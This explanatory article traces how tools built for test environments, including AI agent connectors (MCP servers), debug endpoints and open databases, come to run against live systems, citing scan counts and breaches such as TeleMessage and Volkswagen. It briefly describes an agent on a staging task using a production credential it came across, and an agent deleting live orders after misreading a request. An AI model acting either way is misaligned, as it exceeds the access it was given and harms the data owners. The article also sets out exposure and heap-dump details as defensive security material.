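# How AI tools built for sandboxes end up in production with real privileges

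## How a test tool comes to run with production access

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, with little or no human input between steps. A tool might search a company's orders, edit a file or restart a server. Developers usually build these tools in a test setting, where an open network port or a key that grants too much access can do little harm. Some later run against live systems with the port still open and the same key. This problem is older than AI agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns customers that a test area without spending limits and expiry rules "can easily become an undocumented and unsupportable production environment".

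### Development, staging and production

An environment is the set of machines, settings, data and credentials a program runs with. Production is the environment that holds real data and serves real users. Development is where programmers write code and try it out, often on a single laptop. Staging is a copy of production for trying changes before release. A sandbox is an environment that should be cut off from everything else, so that mistakes inside it do little damage. Companies differ in what they call these environments and where they draw the lines between them.

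Teams relax security outside production for mostly good reasons. Login screens slow down a programmer who restarts the program fifty times a day. Long error messages help the programmer find bugs, though on a live site they would also help an attacker. Broad permissions let developers try new services without asking the security team each time. AWS describes an explicit bargain in which developers get more open permissions in exchange for working within guardrails, technical limits that hold whatever the user intends. The sandbox typically has no connection to other networks, and many organizations forbid customer data in it.

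Model Context Protocol's official tutorial on logins for agent tools, *Understanding Authorization in MCP*, has a small example of such a relaxed setting. It gives a command that starts a login server with "admin" as both the username and password. The command also makes the server listen only on the reader's own machine, so the password hardly matters. A box underneath warns against using the setup in production, but this is only advice, and the password stays the same if somebody changes the network address to let a colleague in.

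Relaxed controls are safe only while the test environment is isolated and its data are fake. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its catalogue of security controls that an organization should protect a test environment at the same level as any live data inside it. A test system with a copy of the customer table therefore needs production-grade security. AWS, in its *Sandbox OU* guidance, advises customers not to promote a sandbox account to another type of environment. Both rules cover whole environments, but a single program, settings file or key can move into production on its own.

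### Environment drift and configuration drift

Environment drift occurs when a tool, setting or credential made for one environment comes to operate in another where the assumptions behind it are false. It is easily confused with configuration drift, an older and narrower term for a system's settings departing over time from their intended state. Morris, who may have coined the older term, applied it in *Configuration Drift* (2012) to running servers that grow increasingly different from one another. According to Infrastructure as Code's *Snowflakes as code*, engineers now mostly use it for a mismatch between the code that describes a system and the running system.

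Configuration drift and environment drift need different remedies. For configuration drift, the essay *Phoenix Server* recommends regularly destroying and rebuilding servers, which wipes out undocumented manual changes. Rebuilding doesn't fix environment drift, because the written configuration is what its author intended, but for a different environment. If that configuration requires no login, the rebuilt server won't require one either, and an automatic comparison of the two will find no difference.

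### Credentials, scope and standing permissions

A credential, or secret, is a password, key or token that proves to a system that the caller may act. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. A token with the scope "files:read" lets its holder read files, but a request to change one should fail unless the token also has "files:write". An administrator key has the widest scope, which makes it convenient in testing because no request is refused for lack of permission.

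A service role is an identity with permissions that belongs to a program rather than a person, such as the job that copies a database every night. It works at any hour with nobody logged in, and it can keep working after the employee who set it up leaves.

An OAuth grant is a standing permission that lets one application act on an account in another, as when a scheduling app reads somebody's calendar. OAuth is the common standard for giving this permission without sharing a password. The application sends the user's browser to a login page, where the user signs in and approves a list of permissions. The login service returns a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an access token and then attaches that token to every later request. In the MCP tutorial's example, the access token expires after an hour. The application can use a second token, the refresh token, to get a new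 access token without asking the user again, so the permission can last much longer than one access token.

A plain key in a settings file involves none of this. It usually has no expiry date unless somebody sets one, and the system that accepts it cannot identify who is using it.

### How an agent reaches a tool

A connector is the software and credentials that let an agent read from or act on another system. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as the Claude desktop app or the code editor Cursor. It runs one or more clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. The server provides the tools. When it receives a request to call a tool with certain arguments, it does the work and returns the result.

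The Model Context Protocol architecture guide makes the host responsible for getting the user's consent and enforcing security policy. Its first design principle is that servers should be "extremely easy to build". This division is sensible when one host starts one server, but it also means a server's author can leave out a great deal and still have a tool that works well.

A server can run in two ways. In the first, called stdio (short for standard input and output), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine. The two exchange messages through the text channels that every command-line program has, so the server needs no network port. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that they don't have to authenticate to each other because the client launched the server itself. The server takes its settings, including any keys, from the environment in which it starts.

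Over HTTP, the server runs as an independent process at a web address and can answer many clients at once. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that a stdio server stays inside the host's trust boundary, while an HTTP server needs the same logins and access controls as any other web application. The host's consent screen protects people who use that host, but it does little to protect an HTTP server, because a stranger can call the server from a program that has no such screen.

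The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most access controls to the builder. Its current login rules, *Authorization* (2026), make authorization optional. MCP had even fewer requirements when it began as a way to connect local tools. A companion page, *Streamable HTTP*, recommends that every connection be authenticated and that a server on somebody's own machine accept connections only from that machine. Both are marked "should", which in technical standards means a strong recommendation rather than a requirement.

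Connectors also normally move from a laptop to a network. At the launch, Anthropic invited business customers to begin by testing servers locally and promised toolkits for "remote production MCP servers" later. By April 2026, in *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP*, the company was advising developers to build remote servers, since only those work across web, mobile and cloud-hosted agents. The July 2026 revision of the protocol made remote servers simpler to run. Servers that used to need special routing and shared storage for their sessions can now run behind an ordinary load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A remote server with a proper OAuth login can be safer than a key in a file on somebody's disk, but the move creates a security problem if developers never build the login.

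### From a laptop to the live database

Suppose a developer at a furniture retailer wants an agent to answer questions such as which orders are running late. In an afternoon, the developer writes a connector, an MCP server with one tool that accepts a database query and runs it. The server uses stdio and has no login. It connects to a test copy of the database, filled with made-up orders. The developer pastes an administrator key into a configuration file because that key is at hand and works for everything in the company's database account. Debugging is on, so the connector also serves a debug endpoint, a web address that lists recent queries, errors and current settings, including the key. The endpoint can be opened only on the developer's laptop.

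These choices rest on four assumptions:

- Only the developer's own programs can call the tool.
- Only the developer can read the debug page.
- The key sits on one disk.
- Every query lands on made-up orders.

All four are true that afternoon, and a security reviewer who looked only at what the connector does on that laptop might well approve it. The reviewer could fairly object only to the key, which already gives access to far more than the test copy.

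Then a colleague in customer service asks to use the connector. Installing it on a second laptop would be fiddly, so the developer puts it on a cloud machine. To let the colleague's agent connect, the developer switches the connector from stdio to HTTP and lets it listen on every network address. The first three assumptions are now false. Anybody who can open a connection to that machine can call the tool and reach the debug page. Depending on the firewall, that could be anyone in the office or anyone on the internet. The key is now also stored on the cloud machine and in any backup of it.

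None of this required a decision beyond the developer's choice to help a colleague. The connector had no login to configure, so nobody was prompted during the move to ask who should have one. Debugging stayed on because it was on by default and nobody had a reason to check it. The key moved with the connector because the connector does not work without it. Everything worked on the first try, which is part of the problem, because a missing login, unlike a wrong password, produces no error message.

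Some weeks later, the colleague complains that the agent keeps describing orders that do not exist. Somebody, perhaps not the original developer, changes one line in the configuration file to switch the agent from the test copy of the database to the live one. The answers improve immediately, but the change makes the fourth assumption false.

The change needed no new permission because the administrator key already covered the live database as well as the test copy. A key limited to the test copy would have failed at this point, and someone would have had to request access to live data. The person approving the request might have asked what the connector was. With the broad key, nobody had to decide whether the tool should have production access. The key also let the tool change and delete orders, though the colleague only wanted to look them up. Whoever edited the line knew the data were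 real but may not have known about the missing login, which the developer had left out weeks earlier for a reason that made sense on a laptop.

### Three conditions for harm

As the example shows, such a tool can do serious harm only when three conditions hold at once: someone or something can reach it, it has real authority, and real data or systems lie behind it. On the laptop, the connector had authority, but nobody else could reach it and the orders were fake. On the cloud machine, others could reach it, but the orders were still fake. After the change of address, all three conditions held.

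That account slightly understates the risk at the middle stage. The debug page showed the key to the live database, so a stranger who read the page could have bypassed the connector and accessed the real orders directly. A tool can therefore expose everything its credentials open, and the address in the configuration file may not show how much that is.

An authorized caller can also do damage. The colleague's agent is allowed to use the connector, but it could misread a request to "clear the late orders" and delete them. A login would keep strangers out but would not prevent this, because the agent could log in too. A read-only key would prevent the deletion, but without a login, a stranger could still read every customer's address.

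A tool can meet the three conditions without being defective, since any useful production connector can be reached by somebody and has authority over something real. In a well-run system, somebody has considered the conditions together and added guardrails to match. The retailer's connector came to meet them one at a time, through the actions of people who each saw only part of the situation.

Test tools and their keys arrive at this state by five main routes:

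- A service accepts connections without a login by default, and keeps doing so after it moves to a network where strangers can reach it.
- A debug endpoint stays open in a live system and gives visitors its settings, its keys or even control of the program.
- A credential leaks through published code, a configuration file or a log, and goes on working for whoever finds it.
- A test account, service role or OAuth grant that nobody watches closely holds permissions over live data.
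- An agent at work on a staging task comes across a credential or connection that opens production, and uses it.

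## Services that accept anyone who can reach them

A program that answers requests over a network listens on an address. If it listens only on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, nothing outside the machine can connect to it. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, shorthand for every address the machine has, anything that can reach the machine can connect unless a firewall blocks it. Programmers call this choice binding, and usually set it with one line in a settings file.

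A program meant to run on the same machine as the application that uses it often has no login, as with the furniture retailer's connector. When someone moves the application to another machine, it can no longer connect to the program, and the quickest fix is to bind the program to 0.0.0.0. If the program's machine has a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can then use the program just as the application does.

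Strangers find such a service within hours. Companies such as Shodan and Censys continuously scan the internet and keep a searchable index of the services that respond, and attackers run their own scans. In *All your (data)base are belong to us*, van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues (2025) connected five MySQL database servers to the internet to observe attackers. The servers held fake data and had an empty administrator password. Attackers wiped all five and left ransom notes. The first attack came after 14 hours on average and 26 hours at most, so even one day is probably too long to leave a test database open.

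### Open databases

The best-documented case is MongoDB, a database that spread widely because it was quick to install and use. According to a student report that SecurityWeek covered, its early defaults suited a database on the same machine as the application, and the setup guides may not have made clear enough that a database on the internet needed access control. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* pointed out in 2015 that MySQL and PostgreSQL, two older databases, listened locally and required some form of login by default. Shodan counted nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers that let anyone in, holding a total of 595 terabytes of data.

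In February 2012 a user, Roman Shtylman, told MongoDB's developers that the database accepted outside connections by default. According to Shodan, the company took more than two years to change the setting. MongoDB's release notes show that from version 2.6 the official packages for the Red Hat and Debian families of Linux accepted only local connections by default. Other downloads still accepted outside connections by default until version 3.6, at the end of 2017.

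The partial change had no obvious effect. Softpedia's *Memcached and Redis servers are in the same situation* put the number of leaking MongoDB databases at about 40,000 in February 2015 and 30,000 in July. *Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing* (Dissent, 2015) reported that the number was rising again by December. Shodan's founder, John Matherly, noticed that many of the open servers ran version 3.0. He believed this version was local-only by default, so he concluded that a lot of people were changing the setting. Some surely were, but version 3.0 also came in downloads that lacked the safer default, so the version number alone does not show how many owners had switched it off.

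Data stores other than MongoDB were also left open. In August 2015 the security firm BinaryEdge found more than 39,000 open MongoDB databases, 35,330 open Redis servers and 118,000 open Memcached servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015). Redis and Memcached often hold only temporary copies of data, to make websites faster, but BinaryEdge told The Register (2015) that the copies could include the session records of logged-in users. It also said that Redis's developers clearly warned against exposing the software directly, and that organizations "keep ignoring these warnings".

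Attackers began to profit from open databases on a large scale in January 2017. They connected, deleted the data and left a note demanding bitcoin for its return, all without malware or a software flaw. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) reports that a scan that month found about 56,000 MongoDB servers, half of them already held for ransom. SecurityWeek's *Over 1,400 MongoDB Databases Ransacked by Threat Actor* puts the total for the whole campaign at over 33,000. Few victims seem to have paid. *Hands Off my Database* (2019) traced 160 payments to the attackers' known addresses, worth 26.35 bitcoin in total. In a later wave, a single group compromised 22,000 servers, according to Trend Micro's *Hacking Groups Attack More than 20 Thousand MongoDB Databases*.

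MongoDB extended the local-only default to every download that December. In *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, Ottenheimer, the company's head of product security, says the change eliminates "whole classes of threats". MongoDB still did not require a login, so an owner could open the database to the network with authentication off, though the release notes warned against it. Eliot Horowitz, MongoDB's chief technology officer, argued that an owner would now have to do this consciously.

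#### Whether exposure fell

The number of open MongoDB servers has since fallen by about 90%. Shodan counted nearly 30,000 in 2015. In January 2026 Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, used Shodan to find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible from the internet, of which 3,100 had no access restrictions. The default probably caused some of the drop, but nobody has isolated its share. The ransom attacks also frightened owners and destroyed many of the open databases, and MongoDB began to sell a hosted version that is locked down from the start. Shodan's methods may also have changed in the more than ten years between the two counts.

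In *NoSQL Breakdown* (2020), Ferrari and colleagues built a tool to check for several popular NoSQL databases, the type that includes MongoDB. Between October 2019 and March 2020, they scanned 67,725,641 addresses belonging to cloud providers and found 12,276 misconfigured databases, or about one for every 5,500 addresses. They also linked 742 websites to databases that anonymous visitors could write to, so a stranger might have altered what those sites showed. The problem thus persisted at least two years after MongoDB changed its default. The scan does not establish a trend, because the earlier counts covered the whole internet and treated each product separately.

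Many of the databases that remain open were probably exposed when they were moved into containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs and usually has its own private network. Inside it, the loopback address reaches only the container itself, so people who package MongoDB often bind it to 0.0.0.0 to let an application outside the container connect. Morag searched Docker Hub, a public library of such packages, over three months and found 763 that did this without requiring a login. Most looked like personal experiments with a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000 each. The packages are safe enough until someone connects the container's port to the host machine's public address, which takes one short command-line option.

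The news-reading service NewsBlur lost data this way. According to the blog post *Yes, the network is hostile, even yours*, NewsBlur moved its MongoDB database from a server into a container, and a Docker default apparently opened the database's port to the internet. Attackers held about 250 gigabytes of data for ransom. MongoDB had a safer default by then, but it covered the server setup that NewsBlur had just left.

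### MCP's login rules

MCP, too, started out on single machines. Zhou and colleagues trace how its authentication rules changed over the first year:

- **November 2024.** The first version did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone.
- **March 2025.** OAuth 2.1 became the required framework for logins over HTTP. Clients had to use a safeguard called PKCE, in which the program that collects a token must produce a one-time secret to prove that it also started the login. The rules also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an application sign itself up with a login service automatically.
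- **June 2025.** Clients got a standard way to discover which login service a server uses. Servers had to check that each token they received was meant for them, so that a token for one server would not open another.
- **November 2025.** The preferred way for an application to identify itself became a document published at a web address. Automatic registration stayed mainly for compatibility with older software.

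Each revision made a proper login more secure, but authorization stayed optional. The "required framework" of March 2025 applies only to developers who choose to include authorization.

Developers' tools matter at least as much as the protocol. Padilla (2026) writes in *Exposed by Design* that the easiest way to create a new MCP server produces an HTTP server with no authentication. FastMCP, a popular software library for building MCP servers, includes an authentication mechanism, but the security company Trend Micro, which now publishes its research as TrendAI, reports in *MCP Security* that very few of the FastMCP servers it examined use it.

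### Counts of open MCP servers

In July 2025 TrendAI published one of the first counts of exposed MCP servers, listing 492 that had neither client authentication nor encryption and together offered 1,402 tools. More than 90% of the servers gave direct read access to the data behind them, and at least eight could create, change or delete resources in a cloud account. A few months later TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* raised the count to 1,467. Of these, 1,227 used SSE, a way of sending messages that MCP had already deprecated. The tool "execute_sql", which runs database queries, appeared on 70 hosts.

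A count by the security company Knostic shows how a search method can decide the result. Knostic used more than 100 Shodan filters to find 1,862 servers and then checked 119 by hand, according to Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. But Knostic had built its map from servers that answered an unauthenticated handshake, the opening exchange between client and server, so a server that rejected unauthenticated connections from the start was unlikely to be in the sample.

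Censys began scanning for MCP servers on 24 April 2026. Its probe connected to each server and recorded the tools, data and prompt templates it offered, but never ran anything. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses on 28 April. By 6 May the count was over 21,000. Most of the increase must come from Censys' scanners reaching more of the internet, because the number of servers can hardly have risen that much in eight days. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the tripling that TrendAI reported.

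Some of the services in Censys's count belong to the same project. One address hosted 177 of them, and 42.6% of all services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other. Nearly 98% reported one of the two oldest versions of the protocol. Few operators may have updated, but the version Censys's probe proposed may also have influenced the result, because client and server agree on a version during the handshake.

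Zhou and colleagues measured authentication more directly. They searched Shodan and FOFA, a similar search engine, for traces of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one a handshake and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server should. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

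The team also inspected a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not seem to hold anything sensitive. One was a company's customer-records system, intended for internal use, whose operator had left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers do not say how many servers they sampled, so readers cannot estimate how many of the 3,233 are equally serious.

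Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers from end to end and found at least one security flaw in every one. The sample included only servers that allowed automatic registration and that an outsider could test, so it left out many behind strict company controls. The result may therefore not apply to the best-protected servers, but it does show that a login page is weak evidence of security.

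In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, collected web addresses from eleven sources, including software registries and the public logs of website certificates, and confirmed 640 live servers over four scans. An automated program then sent requests to 414 of them to look for vulnerabilities. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

The most recent measurement, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), examined source code rather than contacting servers. Its August 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public catalogue from which people install servers, listed 21,643 servers. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it for three signs of open exposure: binding to every address, switching authentication off, and letting scripts on any website call the server. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57%. Kraishan then read 42 of the flagged findings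 and judged 30 to be real, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%. That is probably a little low, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for anything the scanner missed.

### Why the percentages differ

The share of MCP servers that appear open ranges from 7% to 92% across these results, mostly because the researchers differed in what they examined and what they counted as a failure.

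| Source | Servers examined | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No authentication of any kind | 40.55% |
| Padilla, full tests | 414 live servers | No OAuth, with or without another credential | 91.8% |
| Padilla, third scan | 464 live servers | Tools that run without any credential | 22.8% |
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 servers | Code that shows signs of open exposure | 6.83% |

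Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, but some of these may still require a fixed key, which keeps out anyone without it. Padilla's data therefore do not support the paper's later description of 91.8% as the rate of "unauthenticated servers". The comparable figure in the Fudan data is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and those with a fixed key. Much of the difference is probably due to selection, because Padilla left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, as a well-configured OAuth server normally would.

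In Padilla's third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller run tools without a credential. This is the closest match to the Fudan figure of 40.55%, but it is still much lower. The two projects searched in different places and may have used different criteria for open access. Some servers show their list of tools to anyone but require a key to run one. Censys says this may be true of servers in its own results, so any count based on listed tools is best treated as an upper limit on how many servers would let a stranger run tools.

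Unlike a live scan, a review of source code counts servers that never listen on a network. Many servers in the registry use stdio and work this way, so they add to the total but not to the exposure. Code cannot show whether an operator has put a firewall or a login service in front of the server, but it does show which settings will carry over when somebody moves the server to a new machine. Kraishan blames these settings on the templates and frameworks developers start from, where leaving the server open is the easiest option. Age also seems to matter. Among servers that declared the outdated SSE method, 44.2% had at least one finding that Kraishan classed as high-severity, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement.

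#### The number 687

In April 2026, Censys counted 687 services whose tool names suggested control over a computer, such as running commands or managing processes. Padilla also reports the number 687, but for tools that run system commands without authentication, across the 640 servers confirmed in July. The two figures do not confirm each other, because their populations, dates and units all differ.

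Padilla's figure of 687 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Padilla rates servers "critical" if they allow unauthenticated command execution, and the three scans that recorded this rating found 17, 41 and 35 of them. That is at most 93 different servers, which would need an average of more than seven command-execution tools each to reach 687. The first scan, of 72 servers, did not record the rating and could account for some of the 687 tools. The match with Censys's number may be a coincidence or a copying error, and Padilla does cite Censys's data elsewhere. Until somebody checks, the Censys number is safer to quote, as a count of what services advertised. Only about 90 of those services had a tool with a name as plain as "run_command".

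### How many open servers matter

An open server meets only the first of the three conditions for serious harm, which is that a stranger can reach it. The counts give much less information about whether these servers have real authority or real data behind them. Several observations suggest that most do not. The Fudan sample included tests and demonstrations. Censys found a server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" on 18 hosts, offering production database settings and what looked like API keys, and concluded that it was most likely a decoy for attackers or a made-up test. Another server offered a full command line on what seemed to be somebody's personal laptop.

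Many of these servers also disappear quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. According to Padilla, many are previews, experiments or temporary machines that start for an automated test and then shut down. This gives attackers less time, though the MySQL experiment suggests that a server that runs for only an afternoon is not always safe. Servers rated "critical" disappeared less often, with 9 of 41 gone. Padilla thinks this is because people were using them for something close to production work, which is plausible but is a guess based on a small number of servers.

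The history of open databases is a reason not to dismiss open servers as tests. Van Liebergen and colleagues considered whether the databases that attackers wiped were also just tests, and found that victims had made 66 ransom payments in 2024 by 11 April. Few people would pay to recover made-up data. The payments show that some of the wiped databases were valuable, and the customer-records server shows the same for MCP servers, though neither is enough to estimate the share. A company with a valuable server exposed is at risk even if most other open servers are harmless.

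### Servers that change after installation

The server itself often changes, as well as its surroundings. In the registry census, Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. Much of this is ordinary maintenance, and the most common change was a rewritten description.

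A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) deserves more attention because they kept their registry name but moved their web address to a different host. A company might test a connector in staging, approve it and give it a key to live data. If the server's operator later moves the server, the company's requests may go to a machine that nobody at the company has assessed, perhaps with the key attached. MCP does not notify users who have already installed the server of the move. Kraishan alleges no wrongdoing and expects that most of the 370 moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

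The true rate of change is probably higher, because the registry does not record what a server's tools do. A customer could approve a tool that only reads orders, and the tool could later gain the ability to delete them without any trace in the registry. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, so a review at installation can be out of date the same day.

Servers with unannounced changes also had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity security finding compared with other servers. Kraishan interprets both as signs of a developer without much of a release process, and the data cannot show that one causes the other. Kraishan recommends that a user's software remember the host it first connected to and ask for consent again if the host changes. This would catch the 370 moves, but not a server that stays at the same address and changes what its tools do.

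## Debug endpoints left open in live systems

Debug endpoints are often part of a website, which, unlike a database, has to be on the open internet. Whoever opens the site to customers may therefore expose them too.

The best-documented example is Spring Boot Actuator, a monitoring add-on for Spring Boot, which is a popular framework for building applications in the programming language Java. Actuator adds about two dozen web addresses to an application, which Spring's *Endpoints* lists. One reports whether the application is healthy, another shows its settings, and a third shuts it down. Developers can use these addresses instead of logging in to the server and searching by hand. In version 1.5, the addresses shared a network port with the site's ordinary pages by default, so a firewall that let customers reach the site also let them reach the debug addresses. Developers could move the debug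 addresses to a separate port that a firewall could block, but they had to set this up themselves.

Some endpoints give a visitor control as well as information. Spring Cloud Gateway, a related product, forwards requests between a company's systems, and its endpoint lets developers add new routes. A stranger who can use that endpoint may be able to reach internal systems that are normally closed to the internet. In some versions, a flaw disclosed in 2022 also lets the stranger run code on the server. *Under the Radar*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that 28% of cloud environments that used the gateway had at least one copy with the flaw. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if somebody has opened the endpoint, which is closed by default.

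### What a heap dump contains

A Java program keeps the objects it is using in an area of memory called the heap. A heap dump is a file containing a copy of that area. If an application keeps using more memory until it crashes, a developer can open the dump to see what filled the heap. Ullrich (2026), in *Java Spring Boot "heapdump" scans*, compares a heap dump to the core dump that other programs produce when they crash.

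This file contains passwords in plain text because the application has to use them. Even if a company keeps its database password in an encrypted store and never writes it in a settings file, the application has to decrypt it to log in to the database, and the readable copy can stay in memory long afterwards. The same is true of cloud keys. Wiz points out that a dump can also contain the session tokens of users whose requests the application was handling. A session token shows a website that a user has already logged in, so a thief may be able to use it to act as that user.

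Spring now replaces every value on its settings page with asterisks by default, but it can't mask the secrets in a heap dump, which is a raw copy of memory. So the only reliable protection is to keep strangers from getting the file.

### TeleMessage, Volkswagen and Patreon

TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold a modified version of the messaging app Signal that archived users' messages. Mike Waltz, President Trump's national security adviser until May 2025, was among its users. That month, an anonymous hacker told the reporter Lee that breaking in had taken "about 15-20 minutes" (*How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked*, 2025). TeleMessage's archive server had an Actuator address that returned a heap dump of about 150 megabytes to anyone who opened it.

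The dumps contained readable chat messages as well as passwords, because the archive server handled messages unencrypted. Each request produced a new snapshot, so someone who kept sending requests could collect messages as they passed through the server. Lee reports in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* that a second hacker got in the day after the first breach became public. At the size Lee describes, 410 gigabytes would be about 2,700 dumps. TeleMessage has since taken the service down.

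Wiz (2024) reported in December that an application run by Cariad, the Volkswagen group's software company, served a heap dump in which researchers found working credentials for Amazon's cloud in plain text. The credentials gave access to a store of data from electric cars. Flüpke and Kreil presented the case to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"). They counted 807,357 affected vehicles. The location data were precise to about 10 centimetres for 468,721 of them and to about 10 kilometres for the rest. More than 600,000 user records included names and email addresses.

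Volkswagen told *Der Spiegel* that getting to the data required a very complex process with several stages, but the dump supplied the credentials for the later ones. The company also said the exposure involved no sensitive information, although Flüpke and Kreil showed that the locations could reveal where a person lived, worked and took their children to school, and who parked at the offices of Germany's intelligence services. According to Techzine, Cariad says it responded within a day of the club's warning. Flüpke and Kreil say Volkswagen initially forgot to disable one of the compromised passwords.

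The crowdfunding site Patreon had a similar breach in 2015, with different software. Patreon said in a notice, reproduced in Ultima Codex's *Important Security Notice from Patreon* (2015), that someone got in on 28 September through "a debug version of our website that was visible to the public". Nextgov's *Crowdfunding Site Robbed of Donor Personal Information* (2015) reports that the server held a snapshot of the production database. Have I Been Pwned's *Patreon Data Breach* records that the data that later appeared online included more than 2.3 million email addresses and millions of private messages.

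Patreon met the three conditions for harm by moving live data to a test server, whereas the furniture retailer had moved a test tool to live data. NIST's rule on live data in test environments covers this case. Naked Security's *Patreon hacked* (2015) notes that development servers often have monitoring features unfit for the public, or unfinished or untested settings. Patreon shut the server down and moved its other non-production servers behind a firewall. The firewall keeps outsiders away, but anyone who got past it could still reach any live data on those servers.

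### How common open endpoints are

Wiz measured how often its customers left Actuator open. Its percentages are easy to misread because each applies to a smaller group than the one before:

| Cloud environments | Share of the previous row | Share of all environments |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one copy of Actuator | 60% | 60% |
| With a copy reachable from the internet | 11% | 6.6% |
| With a reachable copy that is misconfigured | 24% | About 1.6% |

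Wiz says the problem affects one in four environments with publicly exposed Actuators, which is only about one in 63 of all the environments. These environments belong to companies that pay for a cloud security product, and companies that don't may well do worse.

Wiz reports that 2.3% of individual Actuator copies reachable from the internet served a heap dump without a login, and 4% served the settings page. These rates are much lower than the 24% rate for environments, partly because a company may run dozens of copies and one bad copy is enough to count its whole environment as misconfigured. Multiplying the rates for copies by the rates for environments would not give a valid estimate of how many companies have an open heap dump.

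Estimates of the worldwide total are less useful. Wiz cites a Shodan count of around 92,000 Actuator endpoints. Seven months later, h0wdy (2025), in *Checking the Scope of CVE-2025-48927*, combined results from Shodan and Censys and found 334 addresses. A difference this large almost certainly comes from how each search identified Actuator. Of the 334 addresses, 217 had an open "info" page, which h0wdy took as a sign that their heap dumps might be open too. That may be weak evidence, since Spring Boot 2.0 left the info page open by default but kept the heap dump closed.

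Attackers look for these pages. h0wdy, who writes for the scan-monitoring company GreyNoise, reports that 2,006 addresses scanned for Actuator endpoints over 90 days in 2025. On 27 July 2026 Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS training institute, described requests for heap dumps that came with the username and password "admin", the same pair as in MCP's login tutorial. Ullrich infers that the attacker expects a login and is guessing that the password is weak. Ullrich does not say how many requests there were or whether any succeeded.

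The danger was easy to underrate before TeleMessage. Wiz wrote that it knew of no widely documented attacks through open heap dumps, but warned that some might have gone unnoticed. Cyware's *Exploring Spring Boot Actuator Misconfigurations* (2024) listed Wiz's study on 20 December. The Volkswagen case was public by the end of that month.

### How Spring closed the endpoints

Spring changed Actuator's defaults in several steps, so its history is a rough natural experiment on the effect of safer defaults. Spring's *Monitoring and management over HTTP* describes early versions in which Actuator put every enabled endpoint on the web. An application protected the sensitive ones only if its developer had also added Spring Security, a separate login library.

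Spring Boot 1.5, which Wilkinson (2017) announced that January in *Spring Boot 1.5.1 released*, restricted sensitive endpoints to users with a special role. Some developers noticed at once. In the bug report *Samples using the actuator without Spring Security now returns 401 (e.g. /flyway)*, deinspanjer complained that a page that worked in version 1.4 had stopped working in 1.5. Requiring a login leads to errors and complaints like this one, which give developers a reason to turn the requirement off.

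Version 2.0 went further and took most endpoints off the web, whether or not the application had a login library. Spring (2017) said in a September preview that it wanted to stop Actuator "from exposing sensitive data accidentally". The 2.0 edition of Spring's *Endpoints* lists only "health" and "info" as open on the web by default, and today only "health" is open by default.

Spring (2025) took the latest step in version 3.5, released on 22 May. Developers could previously put the heap dump on the web with one setting, but now they need a second one that permits access to it. According to the release notes, in a Korean translation by luvstudy, the change should make leaks through misconfiguration less likely. It probably most helps developers who open every endpoint with a wildcard, since that no longer includes the heap dump. The release came less than three weeks after the TeleMessage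 breach, which the notes do not mention.

#### Why exposure persisted

Some heap dumps are still open because nobody has updated the application to a version with the new default. Wiz also describes developers who open the endpoints in a test environment to diagnose a problem and forget to close them before release. This environment drift can happen in any version.

Spring's documentation for versions 1.5 and 2.0 and its current edition all give a setting that opens every endpoint without a login, which developers working behind a firewall may prefer. The advice is reasonable for an application that stays behind the firewall, but the setting is saved in the configuration file and remains in force if somebody later moves the application to a public server. The current edition warns developers to check for sensitive information before opening more endpoints.

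An endpoint can also come bundled with another product. Zipkin, which traces requests through a company's systems, had a similar heap dump endpoint through version 3.5.1, according to GitLab's *Zipkin Server vulnerable to Insecure Resource Initialization through its /heapdump endpoint*. Someone who installs Zipkin may never have heard of Actuator or read its release notes.

It is unclear which of these causes applied at TeleMessage. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48927* (2025), the breach's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, classes it as an insecure default but does not give the version of Actuator. That label is correct if TeleMessage ran a version older than 1.5, but if it ran a newer one, somebody at the company must have weakened the settings. h0wdy's description of Actuator as open by default is accurate only for the older versions, and only for applications without Spring Security.

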